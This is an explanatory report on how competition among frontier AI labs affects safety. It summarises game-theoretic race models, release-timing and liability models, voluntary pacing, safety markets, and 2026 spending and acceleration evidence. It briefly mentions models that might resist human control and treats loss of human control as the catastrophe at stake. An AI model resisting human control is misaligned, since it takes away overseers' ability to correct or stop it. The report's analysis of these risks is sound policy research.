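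The earlier model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues found that the total danger rises as the loser's share of it grows, because losers tend to be weaker teams, which cut more corners. Each team also has less reason to invest in safety when the outcome depends partly on what the other does. Their version probably fits frontier AI better, because a lab that comes second still releases its model, often within months.

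In these models, each lab decides only once. Fudenberg and Koh study labs that can hide their progress and respond to each other over time, which raises the separate question of whether labs can hold back together.

### A fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

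A small example with the same features shows how this can happen. Suppose *n* firms split a pool of resources equally, and each puts a share *v* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of reaching AGI in any month is proportional to what it spends on speed. If it gets there first, the chance of catastrophe is *v*, so a firm that puts a quarter of its resources into speed runs a 25 percent risk. The winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. Firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, and if the whole pool went into speed, AGI would take 10 months on average.

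| Firms | Share spent on speed (also the chance of catastrophe) | Average wait for AGI | What each firm expects from AGI when it arrives | Chance of catastrophe if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 73 months | +73 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 46 months | +17 | 21.2% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 40 months | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.6% | 38 months | −8 | 26.9% |
| 6 | 28.1% | 36 months | −16 | 28.7% |

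A lone firm has no rivals to overtake, so its only reason to speed up is to collect its reward sooner. When one of six equal firms speeds up, five-sixths of the wins that come from its added speed would otherwise have gone to rivals. Taking wins from rivals, known as business stealing, gives each firm another reason to hurry.

### Racing at a loss

In this example, AGI stops being worth having when there are three firms, a number Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the critical market size. Firms expect to gain from AGI when there are fewer than three of them, and when there are more, they race even though they expect to lose. With four firms, each has a one in four chance of winning, and the winner has a 73.4 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so each firm's expected gain is 18.4. The 26.6 percent risk of catastrophe brings an expected loss of 26.6, leaving each firm with a net expected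 loss of 8.2.

A firm that dropped out while the other three carried on would do worse, because it would still face the 26.6 percent risk but could no longer win. In a UChicago Harris (2026) article on the paper, Dziuda explains that firms still race "because other firms are racing". The school adds that this helps explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds every company would relieve each of the pressure to keep up.

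The prospect of a larger catastrophe does not always deter labs from racing. Suppose that two labs can each release a system with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and the first to release gains 100 if nothing goes wrong. Releasing first has an expected value of 70 minus 30 percent of the lab's loss in a catastrophe. Letting the rival release first has an expected value of zero minus the same 30 percent. Releasing first is better by 70 whether the loss would be 50 or 5,000, so both labs will hurry. The size of the loss does matter if a lab can make its own system safer than its rival's, as in the table's example, or if the law makes the lab that released the system pay more than the other.

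Extra resources make firms more careful when there are fewer firms than the critical number and less careful when there are more, though AGI arrives sooner in both cases. In the example, each firm compares the value of reaching AGI now with the value of letting the race continue. With two firms, letting it continue has positive value because the firm may still win later. More resources shorten that wait, so the firm can be more careful. With six firms, letting the race continue has negative value. More resources then bring the expected loss closer, and a firm can improve its position only by trying harder to win.

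In the example, doubling resources changes the risk by less than one percentage point when there are two or more firms, so the change of direction may matter little in practice. Still, it is a reason to doubt that limiting labs' computing power always makes them safer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so that they have the resources for both safety and capability research. The argument assumes that firms would put some of the extra money into safety, as they do in the model.

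### What a month of delay is worth to a lab

Gan assumes instead that each lab runs its own compute, so a new lab adds to the industry's total. In this model, every lab keeps 5 percent of its compute for safety research, and any extra capability research takes compute from customers. The number of labs therefore can't change the safety share, but it changes the danger by changing how fast the labs move.

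The danger rises with capability and falls as safety researchers learn more. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. Slower development gives researchers more time before each new level, but it also prolongs exposure to existing systems.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole takeoff period as a cumulative hazard *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 1.386 means a 75 percent probability. The value of a month, *V*, is how much one more month of delay lowers *H*. If *V* is 0.083 (8.3 percent), the month lowers the hazard from 1.386 to 1.303 and the probability from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

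Each lab wants to survive, finish early and win a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all of them. Suppose *N* labs are tied and one speeds up enough to finish a month sooner.

- **Danger.** Each lab's own development accounts for 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so finishing a month sooner adds *V*/*N*.
- **Time.** The lab collects its reward a month earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r*.
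- **The prize.** A month's lead multiplies the lab's odds of beating each rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much a lead counts. Its chance of winning rises by about κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². If the prize makes up a share π of the industry's total future value, this raises the lab's expected reward by a proportion κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

A lab stops speeding up when the added danger equals the two gains:

*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

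Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

A racing lab won't accept a month of delay unless it lowers the hazard by at least this amount, called the racing hurdle. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which gives a hurdle of 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains a lead and the labs count the whole hazard, so they accept any month of delay worth at least *r*, or 0.25 percent. When labs race, a month of delay must be worth at least 8.3 percent, 33 times as much. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

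### Two, three and four labs

Adding a lab raises both parts of the hurdle, because each lab takes a smaller fraction of the danger into account and has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize shrinks as a share of the industry's value, but not enough to cancel this effect.

| | Hurdle (per month) | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
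|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The row for three labs is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three labs would put half their compute into research. The other rows follow from that choice, so they show how the incentives change if the scenario is right, but they are not independent evidence that three labs would face a 75 percent risk.

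Adding a lab makes the most difference when there are only a few. Going from two labs to three shortens the takeoff period by almost ten months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. A fourth lab adds 6 points, and a fifth adds nothing because the labs already spend 95 percent of their compute on capability research and 5 percent on safety.

In the model, four labs leave no compute for customers because service revenue does not count towards a lab's reward. This outcome is unlikely in practice. Anthropic, for example, could hardly meet its commitments to its cloud suppliers without serving customers. A model that included revenue would probably show a slower race among four labs, unless investors were willing to pay for everything until the race ended.

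The value of a lead matters about as much as the number of labs. With κ = 0.075, a lab that is one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. If a lead counted half as much, three labs would put only 8 percent of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it counted twice as much, they would race as hard as four labs do in the table. Nobody has measured κ for frontier AI. Many large firms use several providers and move work between them, which suggests that a lead in sales is worth less than κ = 0.075 implies. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead could be worth much more.

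Gan also separates the effect of competing for the prize from the effect of each lab ignoring part of the danger it creates. If speed did not help a lab win the prize, three labs would use 0.33 percent of their compute for research, with a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. If each lab counted all of the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, it would use 3.1 percent, with a 33 percent chance. Labs use 50 percent only when both effects are present, because counting only a third of the danger in effect triples the weight a lab gives to every reason to hurry.

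The contest therefore accounts for 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it is the first force removed, 39 percent if it is the second, and 65 percent on average.

### More safety research, published findings and one cautious lab

When labs are required to do more safety research, they respond by speeding up, which offsets part of the benefit. If every lab must double its safety share to 10 percent of compute, racing labs raise their capability research from 50 to 58.9 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 67.5 percent. If the safety share is 25 percent, they put all the remaining compute into capability research, and the chance falls to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed to the 25 percent share would lower it to 4.1 percent.

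Better safety research also leads labs to race faster. If each month of research taught the labs 25 percent more, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the original speed, but only to 66 percent once the labs sped up. In Gan's calculations with more productive research, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Gan expects the same problem with the audits in the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

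Publishing research findings works much better in the model. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, no lab could get ahead, so speed would not help win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so that lab would bear all the danger its research added. The labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone enforcing one. Gan calls this an ideal case. A delay before publication gives the publishing lab a head start, labs can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. The model also counts only a loss of human control as catastrophe, so it leaves out the risk that published methods would help people who want to do harm.

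Limiting research at one lab lowers the chance of catastrophe far less than limiting it at every lab. If one of three labs cut its research to the common-rule level of 0.06 percent, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. If the cautious lab cut its research to 10 percent instead, its rivals would cut theirs to 46 percent and the chance of catastrophe would be 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three labs cut to 10 percent.

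UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the model with fixed resources, in which a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down and can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model with *N* labs, when one lab slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each lab keeps without winning it. That is three times with three labs and eight times with four. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. One lab's caution may therefore be less likely to slow its rivals when there are more labs, although larger cuts can still do so.

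### Adding compute or dividing it

The two 2026 models differ on whether a new lab adds compute to the industry, which matters a great deal for the pace of progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that demand for compute has historically exceeded its available capacity. If the other labs are equally short of compute, a new lab gets its chips partly by outbidding them. Over several years, its orders may lead manufacturers to make more chips.

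Under Gan's formula for the takeoff period, three labs that each put the maximum 95 percent of their compute into capability research would take 14.6 months. If the same total compute were split among four such labs, they would take 16.1 months. Six would take about 18.3 months, slightly longer than three labs that spend only half of their compute on research. The formula assumes that labs have equal shares of compute and do not learn from each other. If it is roughly right, adding labs without adding chips might not speed up progress, even if every lab put as much compute as possible into capability research.

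The result was different in the example with a fixed pool because any of the firms might reach AGI first in a given month, so their chances add up. In Gan's model, progress follows a fixed schedule, and two half-sized labs reach AGI later than one big lab. AI development is probably somewhere in between, because large training runs favour a few big labs and the search for new methods favours several independent teams.

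### More labs that could each cause a disaster

Gan's main results also assume that total danger for a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each lab contributes a third of it when there are three labs and a quarter when there are four. This isolates the effect of competition on incentives, but it seems unrealistic, because a fourth lab with an equally capable system adds another place where something can go wrong.

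If each lab is as dangerous as one of the original three, the hurdle is 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Labs would then race slightly less hard as the field grew beyond three, because each one's expected share of the prize would shrink while its own danger stayed the same. Even so, in the cases Gan calculated, the overall chance of catastrophe rises with each added lab, from one to five.

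By the same reasoning, a merger that closes one lab removes both a source of danger and a rival. If the merged lab keeps training two frontier systems, the merger removes only the rival.

### How dangerous the race is to begin with

The 75 percent risk is far above what most AI researchers expect. Gan cites surveys in which the median researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, although the researchers were not asked to assume a full-speed takeoff. Gan also redoes all the calculations with a 25 percent risk, refitting κ so that three labs still put half of their compute into research.

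| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Racing hurdle, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Research share if speed did not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Contest's share of the gap in risk (average of both orders) | 65% | 44% |

The common rule still removes most of the danger, but the gap is 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the hazard externality explains more of it than the contest does. When the risk is below about 12 percent, three labs would put more than half of their compute into research even without a contest, because the danger each one takes into account is too small to outweigh the benefit of finishing sooner.

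The length of the takeoff matters too. If it lasted 9 or 12 months at half the labs' compute, three labs with the same κ would race at the 95 percent limit. If it lasted 36 months, they would spend 33 percent on research and face a 66 percent risk. A very short takeoff leaves less time to benefit from safety learning and makes each month of exposure more dangerous.

The common rule in these tables also does not show what would be best for society. It maximises the labs' joint profits and survival without counting the harm to everyone else, which would favour going even slower, or customers' gains from having better models sooner, which would favour going faster. Competition from abroad might also make a 69-month takeoff impossible to sustain. Gan finds that if a common rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best rule would set a research share of 7.7 percent and leave a 47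 percent chance of catastrophe.

Safety research can draw compute from customer services as well as from capability research, though simpler models assume it competes only with the latter. In his companion paper, Gan models a regulator that takes extra safety compute from customers while capability research keeps its pace. In the model, using more of that compute early deprives customers of about two months' worth of services and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent, depending on the starting risk. That calculation is for a single regulated lab. In a competitive market, a lab that did this alone would offer slower or scarcer service than its rivals and lose customers to them, and those customers' payments would help fund the rivals' research.

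## Can competing labs hold back, or compete on safety?

Competing labs can hold back without a regulator if a disaster would ruin all of them and each would soon notice a rival speeding up. They can also profit from safer models if customers recognise safety and will pay for it. These conditions are hardest to meet for rare disasters whose victims are mostly not customers.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing, meaning slower capability development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon supported the call. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading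 firms' profits.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh study when two profit-seeking firms, each free to change its speed at any time, would pace themselves without a government rule. In their model, a safety threshold represents the state of safety research and society's readiness, and it rises at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' full speed. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

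Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 50 percent and lowers its rival's by 40 percent, and that the safety threshold rises at half that speed. (All rates here are continuous.) If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 10 percent a year. If both keep level with the threshold, each firm's profit grows by 5 percent a year and there is no danger. Racing together is therefore better for the firms only if the danger above the threshold is less than 5 percent a year.

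A second cutoff applies to a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, its own development adds 25 percentage points less to its profit each year, but it avoids the danger until the rival catches up. Slowing is better for the leader if the danger is above 25 percent a year. In general, the first cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the second is (1 − *g*)*α*, where *α* is the effect of a firm's own progress on its profit and *β* is the effect of its rival's.

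The cutoffs separate three levels of danger. When the danger is low, only racing is stable, because either firm would gain by abandoning a joint slowdown. When the danger is high, racing is not stable, because a leader would slow down even if its rival never did. In between, either racing or a joint slowdown can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The table shows how these ranges shift with the speed of safety progress.

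| Speed of safety progress, as a share of full speed | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Danger below 8% a year | 8–40% | Above 40% |
| 50% | Below 5% | 5–25% | Above 25% |
| 80% | Below 2% | 2–10% | Above 10% |

Fast safety progress favours pacing because firms that keep level with the threshold give up less growth. Patience also favours pacing if the danger increases with distance above the threshold, because a patient firm gives more weight to later danger. After four years, two firms racing at twice the threshold's speed would be above it by two years of development at their racing speed. A lab that might soon run out of money would give that later danger little weight.

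Both cutoffs are proportional to the commercial value of progress, so if a year of development affected both firms' profits twice as much, the danger would have to be twice as high before pacing became possible. Business spending on AI has been growing very fast, which makes voluntary restraint harder to sustain.

In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up does well if the rival then slows too. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had never slowed. The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up, much as members of a price cartel threaten a price war.

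Pacing also requires the leader to let its rival catch up, which a lab with a long lead may refuse to do. It is also less attractive to firms that are already above the threshold. Suppose the danger above the threshold is 15 percent a year, the threshold rises at half speed, and firms discount future profits at 20 percent a year. For firms starting at the threshold, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit each and racing is worth 4. Firms already above it must stop growing until safety catches up, and they still face the danger while they wait. In the model, two tied firms will do this only if the wait is shorter than about 3.4 years. Labs that delay restraint for too long might therefore find racing more profitable.

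### Progress that rivals cannot see

Labs often use a new model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay before a rival can see a firm's progress. During that delay, a firm can break an informal agreement and race in secret. If the threshold rises at half speed, a year of secret racing gives the firm a lead of half a year's development. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap if the first firm keeps going at full speed.

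In the same example, with a discount rate of 20 percent, the longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the danger:

| Danger above the threshold, per year | Longest delay at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| 6% | 4 months |
| 10% | 20 months |
| 15% | 44 months |

Pacing cannot last when the danger is below 5 percent, however short the delay in detecting hidden progress, but it can last above 25 percent, however long the delay. Hidden progress therefore matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Labs could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, follow their internal work. This might benefit the labs, since each could slow down with less fear that the others were cheating.

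Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. Both assumptions are doubtful for a lab that uses its best model for research. They also assume that the safety threshold rises by itself, at no cost to the firms, so their analysis shows when firms would slow down but not whether they would spend more on safety.

The model has only two firms, and the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. If the same were true of five labs, one that refused to slow down could keep the danger rising. Each lab would also have four rivals to watch, so restraint is probably easier in a concentrated market. Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of the gain from a common rule, which also suggests that most labs would have to take part.

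### Releasing now or testing first

Labs that race to develop a model can still choose when to release it. Choi and colleagues compare releasing a model immediately with testing it for one more period first, starting with a firm that has no rivals. There are two periods, which count equally. A safe model earns a profit of 1 in each period that it is on sale. An unsafe model causes a catastrophe as soon as the firm releases it, and the firm then withdraws it and pays a liability, here set at 4. The tests catch 80 percent of unsafe models and never reject a safe one.

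Let *λ* be the chance that the model is unsafe. Releasing at once is worth 2(1 − *λ*) − 4*λ* = 2 − 6*λ*. Testing first is worth (1 − *λ*) − 0.2 × 4*λ* = 1 − 1.8*λ*, because the firm gives up one period of sales but bears the loss from an unsafe model only if its tests miss the problem.

| Chance that the model is unsafe | Value of releasing at once | Value of testing first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
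| 10% | 1.40 | 0.82 | Release at once |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | Release at once |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.46 | Test first |
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.10 | Test first |
| 60% | −1.60 | −0.08 | Never release |

The two values are equal when *λ* is about 24 percent, and testing first stops being profitable at about 56 percent. The firm will therefore release at once if *λ* is below 24 percent, test first if it is between 24 and 56 percent, and never release if it is above 56 percent.

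The firm accepts such a high risk partly because a release also reveals whether the model is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. If withdrawal were impossible and an unsafe model did the same harm in both periods, the cutoff for immediate release would fall from 24 percent to about 12 percent. Developers of open-weight models are in roughly this position because they can't recall downloaded copies.

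The other reason is that the firm may pay for only part of the harm. The liability rule *L* = *D*/(1 + *C*) would make it pay half of the social harm if its customers gain as much as it earns, so its liability for a harm of 20 should be 10 instead of 4. It would then release at once only if the risk were below 11 percent and never if the risk were above 33 percent, which are the best cutoffs for society. But a lab may not have assets worth ten periods of profit, and then the rule would not work fully.

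### Rushing to be first and waiting for a rival

A second firm may take customers from a firm that stops to test, and its own release may reveal something about whether similar models are safe. Choi and colleagues show that the risk of losing customers can make both firms release too early, while the chance to learn from the other's release can make both wait too long, compared with the timing that would maximise their joint profit.

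The table applies their formulas to two cases, with a liability of 4 and equal weight on both periods as before. In the first, tests catch every unsafe model, each model has a 22 percent chance of being unsafe, and the two firms' risks are moderately correlated. A firm that releases a safe model first keeps 70 percent of the market after its rival enters. In the second, tests catch only 75 percent of unsafe models, each model has a 28 percent chance of being unsafe, and the models are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. The first mover with a safe model keeps 60 percent of the market.

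| Expected profit | Both release at once | Only one releases at once | Both test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests, large first-mover advantage | 0.38 each | 0.47 for the first, 0.29 for the other | 0.43 each |
| Weaker tests, identical risks | 0.16 each | 0.03 for the first, 0.29 for the other | 0.12 each |

In the first case, both firms would be better off if both tested. But each gains by releasing immediately, whether or not the other tests, so both release without testing. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If going first secured only 60 percent of the market, either outcome could last, with both firms testing or both releasing immediately, and a firm might release early only because it expected its rival to. At 55 percent, both firms would test.

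In the second case, at least one firm should release, because use in the market would reveal whether the shared technology is safe. But each firm prefers to let the other take the risk, so neither releases. As the first-mover advantage grows, firms tend to rush instead of waiting, unless the risk is so high that waiting is still better for them.

The two errors don't matter equally to the public. When the possible harm is very large and the two periods count about equally, society does best if neither firm releases early. Waiting for a rival then costs the firms some profit but protects everyone else. The analysis leaves out the option of releasing a model to a few selected customers first, which would reveal some of the risks while exposing fewer people.

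The size of the first-mover advantage therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI led early in business API spending but now has a much smaller share than Anthropic, so a lead in sales may not last. If so, labs have less to fear from a delay than their hurry suggests. But labs use similar methods, so their models are likely to be safe or unsafe together. If safety tests are good, this makes a race to the bottom more likely, because a firm with a safe model will probably face a rival that also has one.

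Under the same assumptions, a single owner of both firms would test in the first case and release at least one model in the second. Concentration would remove both errors, but the owner would still ignore harm beyond its liability. Choi and colleagues also leave out spending on safety, so their results concern only the timing of releases.

### Safety spending by firms that use a model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses spending directly, in a market where one lab supplies a model to several competing firms. The firms could be travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice, which would lose the agencies money and damage their reputations. The lab can make the model safer for every agency, and each agency can train its own version further with its own data.

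Competition among the agencies encourages this extra training, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. Part of that gain is only a transfer from its rivals, so business stealing, which is wasteful in many races, here leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

More rivals do not mean more safety spending by each one, though. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms whose products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), assuming that a lab does little safety training of its own and that doubling the safety data halves the avoidable accident cost. Amounts are scaled so that each of two competing firms would choose 100.

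| | 2 firms | 4 firms | 8 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data that each firm chooses | 100 | 85 | 68 |
| Amount per firm that would maximise joint profit | 77 | 49 | 29 |

Each firm spends more than is best for the industry, and the gap widens as firms are added. But each firm sells less when it has more rivals, so it gains less from preventing accidents and spends less on preventing them.

The lab earns money from safety only by charging its customers more, and it has to bargain over the price. Suppose an improvement would cost the lab $60 million and save its customers $100 million. If bargaining would give the lab half of the saving, or $50 million, it won't make the improvement, even though the lab and its customers together would gain $40 million. The customers could pay the lab extra, but each would prefer the others to pay.

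Tsoy finds that if switching between labs is costly, adding more labs would lower customers' fees but leave safety investment unchanged. This would mean that concentration among labs hardly matters for this kind of safety. But in the same model, a lab invests more when it has more customers, because one improvement helps them all, so splitting the same customers among more labs would presumably reduce what each lab invests.

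These results cover ordinary errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. Developers can reduce these errors steadily with more training data, and the errors cost the firms that use the model money. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and a travel agency that uses a model, for example, has no commercial reason to pay to protect strangers from them.

### Does safety sell?

Some labs, most prominently Anthropic, argue that competition can improve safety. They say that customers prefer a model they can trust, so the safest lab wins business, and that other labs then have to adopt its standards. Anthropic's leaders call this a "race to the top". If the first claim is right, closely matched rivals should have a strong reason to make their models safer.

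Gertz and Kilcrease find some support for this in interviews with AI developers, business users, investors and officials. Established companies tend to be cautious about AI because they have to satisfy regulators, their security staff monitor how they use new tools, and they want to understand a model before they let it make decisions. Operators of critical infrastructure could also face lawsuits if an AI system disrupted an essential service. Gertz and Kilcrease think that labs competing for such customers could enter a race to the top, with imperfect but real benefits for national security.

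They also explain why this demand may not reach the labs in a useful form. Labs publish a "model card" describing each new model's abilities and risks, but the cards follow no common format and are mainly for technical specialists. Outside assessments by METR and Epoch AI are mostly for researchers. These sources hardly help a company judge which of two AI products is less risky for its own purposes, so it may buy a riskier product than it wants, or none at all. Insurers could help it compare, but some large ones have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies because they can't estimate the risk.

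This evidence consists of interviews and argument, and does not show how much more companies pay for a safer model or how many have switched labs over safety. Anthropic's growing share of business spending is consistent with the claim that safety attracts customers, but customers may be choosing its models for their performance rather than their safety. A useful test would be whether, among models of similar ability and price, those independently measured as safer gained more customers.

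Gertz and Kilcrease expect consumers to demand less safety than businesses do. A lab may also see less need for safeguards on a model it never plans to release, so any customer pressure would have less effect on a leading lab that does more of its research with unreleased models.

Even business demand favours some kinds of safety over others. A bank can often notice when a model leaks its data or invents figures, but it can't observe whether the lab has protected the model's parameters from theft or tested for signs that the model would resist human control. Competition should improve the qualities customers can see, but it may draw staff away from work on the others.

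The two halves of the labs' argument are also in tension. A lab can charge more for a safeguard only while its rivals lack it. Once they copy it, it protects more people but no longer wins customers, so the first lab earns less from developing it. A steady race to the top requires labs to keep finding new safeguards that customers value, and to copy each other slowly enough for the first one to profit. Cheap safeguards that buyers can check should spread most easily. Rivals have a reason not to copy an expensive one that slows a model down or delays its release.

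Governments are the customers most likely to care about harm to third parties, and any safety requirements they write into contracts could become industry standards. But Gertz and Kilcrease warn that governments may also press labs to remove safeguards for military or police work. In spring 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a contract dispute over this issue.

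## What have the labs' spending and conduct shown so far?

Spending on AI has risen steeply and progress has sped up while the number of developers at the economic frontier grew from two to eight. Demand, chip supply and AI's own contribution to research all grew in the same years, and any of them could have caused much of the change. The evidence on safety is thinner and mixed. Several labs have made their safeguards depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic, which receives the largest share of business spending, held back its most capable models twice in 2026.

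### Capital spending and research compute

The largest sums come from the companies that build data centres. Tom's Hardware reported that the four biggest were on course to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. In *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, it put their total capital spending for the year 77 percent above the roughly $410 billion of 2025. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over the next five years, an average of more than $1.4 trillion a year.

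These totals are weak evidence of rivalry among labs, because most of the capacity does not go to frontier labs, and Amazon and Microsoft earn rent on their chips whichever lab wins. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

The labs' compute has grown faster than the world's because their revenue and funding have grown quickly. Epoch AI points out that this can't go on for many years. Once the top labs use a much larger share of all chips, their growth will depend on how many chips the world makes. A lab could then speed up mainly by outbidding another lab, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' assumption of a fixed pool of resources would fit the industry better than it does now.

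Mills thinks rivalry explains part of the spending. Labs going public at very high valuations have to keep offering better models to justify those valuations, and they also have to stop customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models. This is plausible, but a growing market would give even a monopolist a reason to invest more.

### Progress that money does not measure

Spending is also only a rough guide to progress. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer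 than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the count includes training after pretraining.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is consistent with algorithms being important, because labs need compute to find better ones. If algorithms matter this much, the effect of competition depends heavily on how well labs keep their methods secret.

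### A faster pace with several causes

Capabilities have improved faster since the field became more crowded. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. OpenAI had a clear lead with GPT-4 during much of the slower period, but many labs had matched that model by late 2024. This pattern is consistent with theories in which closely matched rivals race harder.

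The timing also fits a technical explanation, because the acceleration roughly coincided with a shift towards reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Competition may have pushed labs to find and copy this method sooner. But a lab with no close rival could also have developed it, and OpenAI, which released the first well-known reasoning model, was the most established lab at the time.

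How often labs release models is a weaker measure of investment. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 ready by February 2026, gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview in April and released Claude Fable 5 in June. That is a new model about every two months, but a lab can release the same improvement all at once or in three smaller steps, and it may choose frequent releases only for the publicity.

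Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to a METR assessment reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees about AI's share of the acceleration, which he puts below half. In his model, progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is research compute. If AI tools double what a lab's researchers get done and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 46 percent. If the lab also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. More productive researchers have more ideas to test, so a lab has good reason to buy that extra compute, but Tadepalli counts its effect separately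 from AI's.

Both estimates make it hard to attribute the pace simply to rivalry. A lone lab with the same tools would also have found it worthwhile to buy more compute. Chipmakers sell faster chips to every lab, so a lab with a flat budget would have sped up too. Rivalry probably adds urgency to using these advantages, but nobody has measured how much.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could speed up other developers. Competition between the labs therefore leaves the public knowing less about the risk.

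### No common way to count safety spending

Companies report research spending under accounting rules, but no such rules exist for safety spending. The clearest published figure covers one week at one lab. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI used about 12 percent. Gan's racing model assumes that safety gets 5 percent of all compute, which is of the same order, though it is a share of all compute rather than of research compute.

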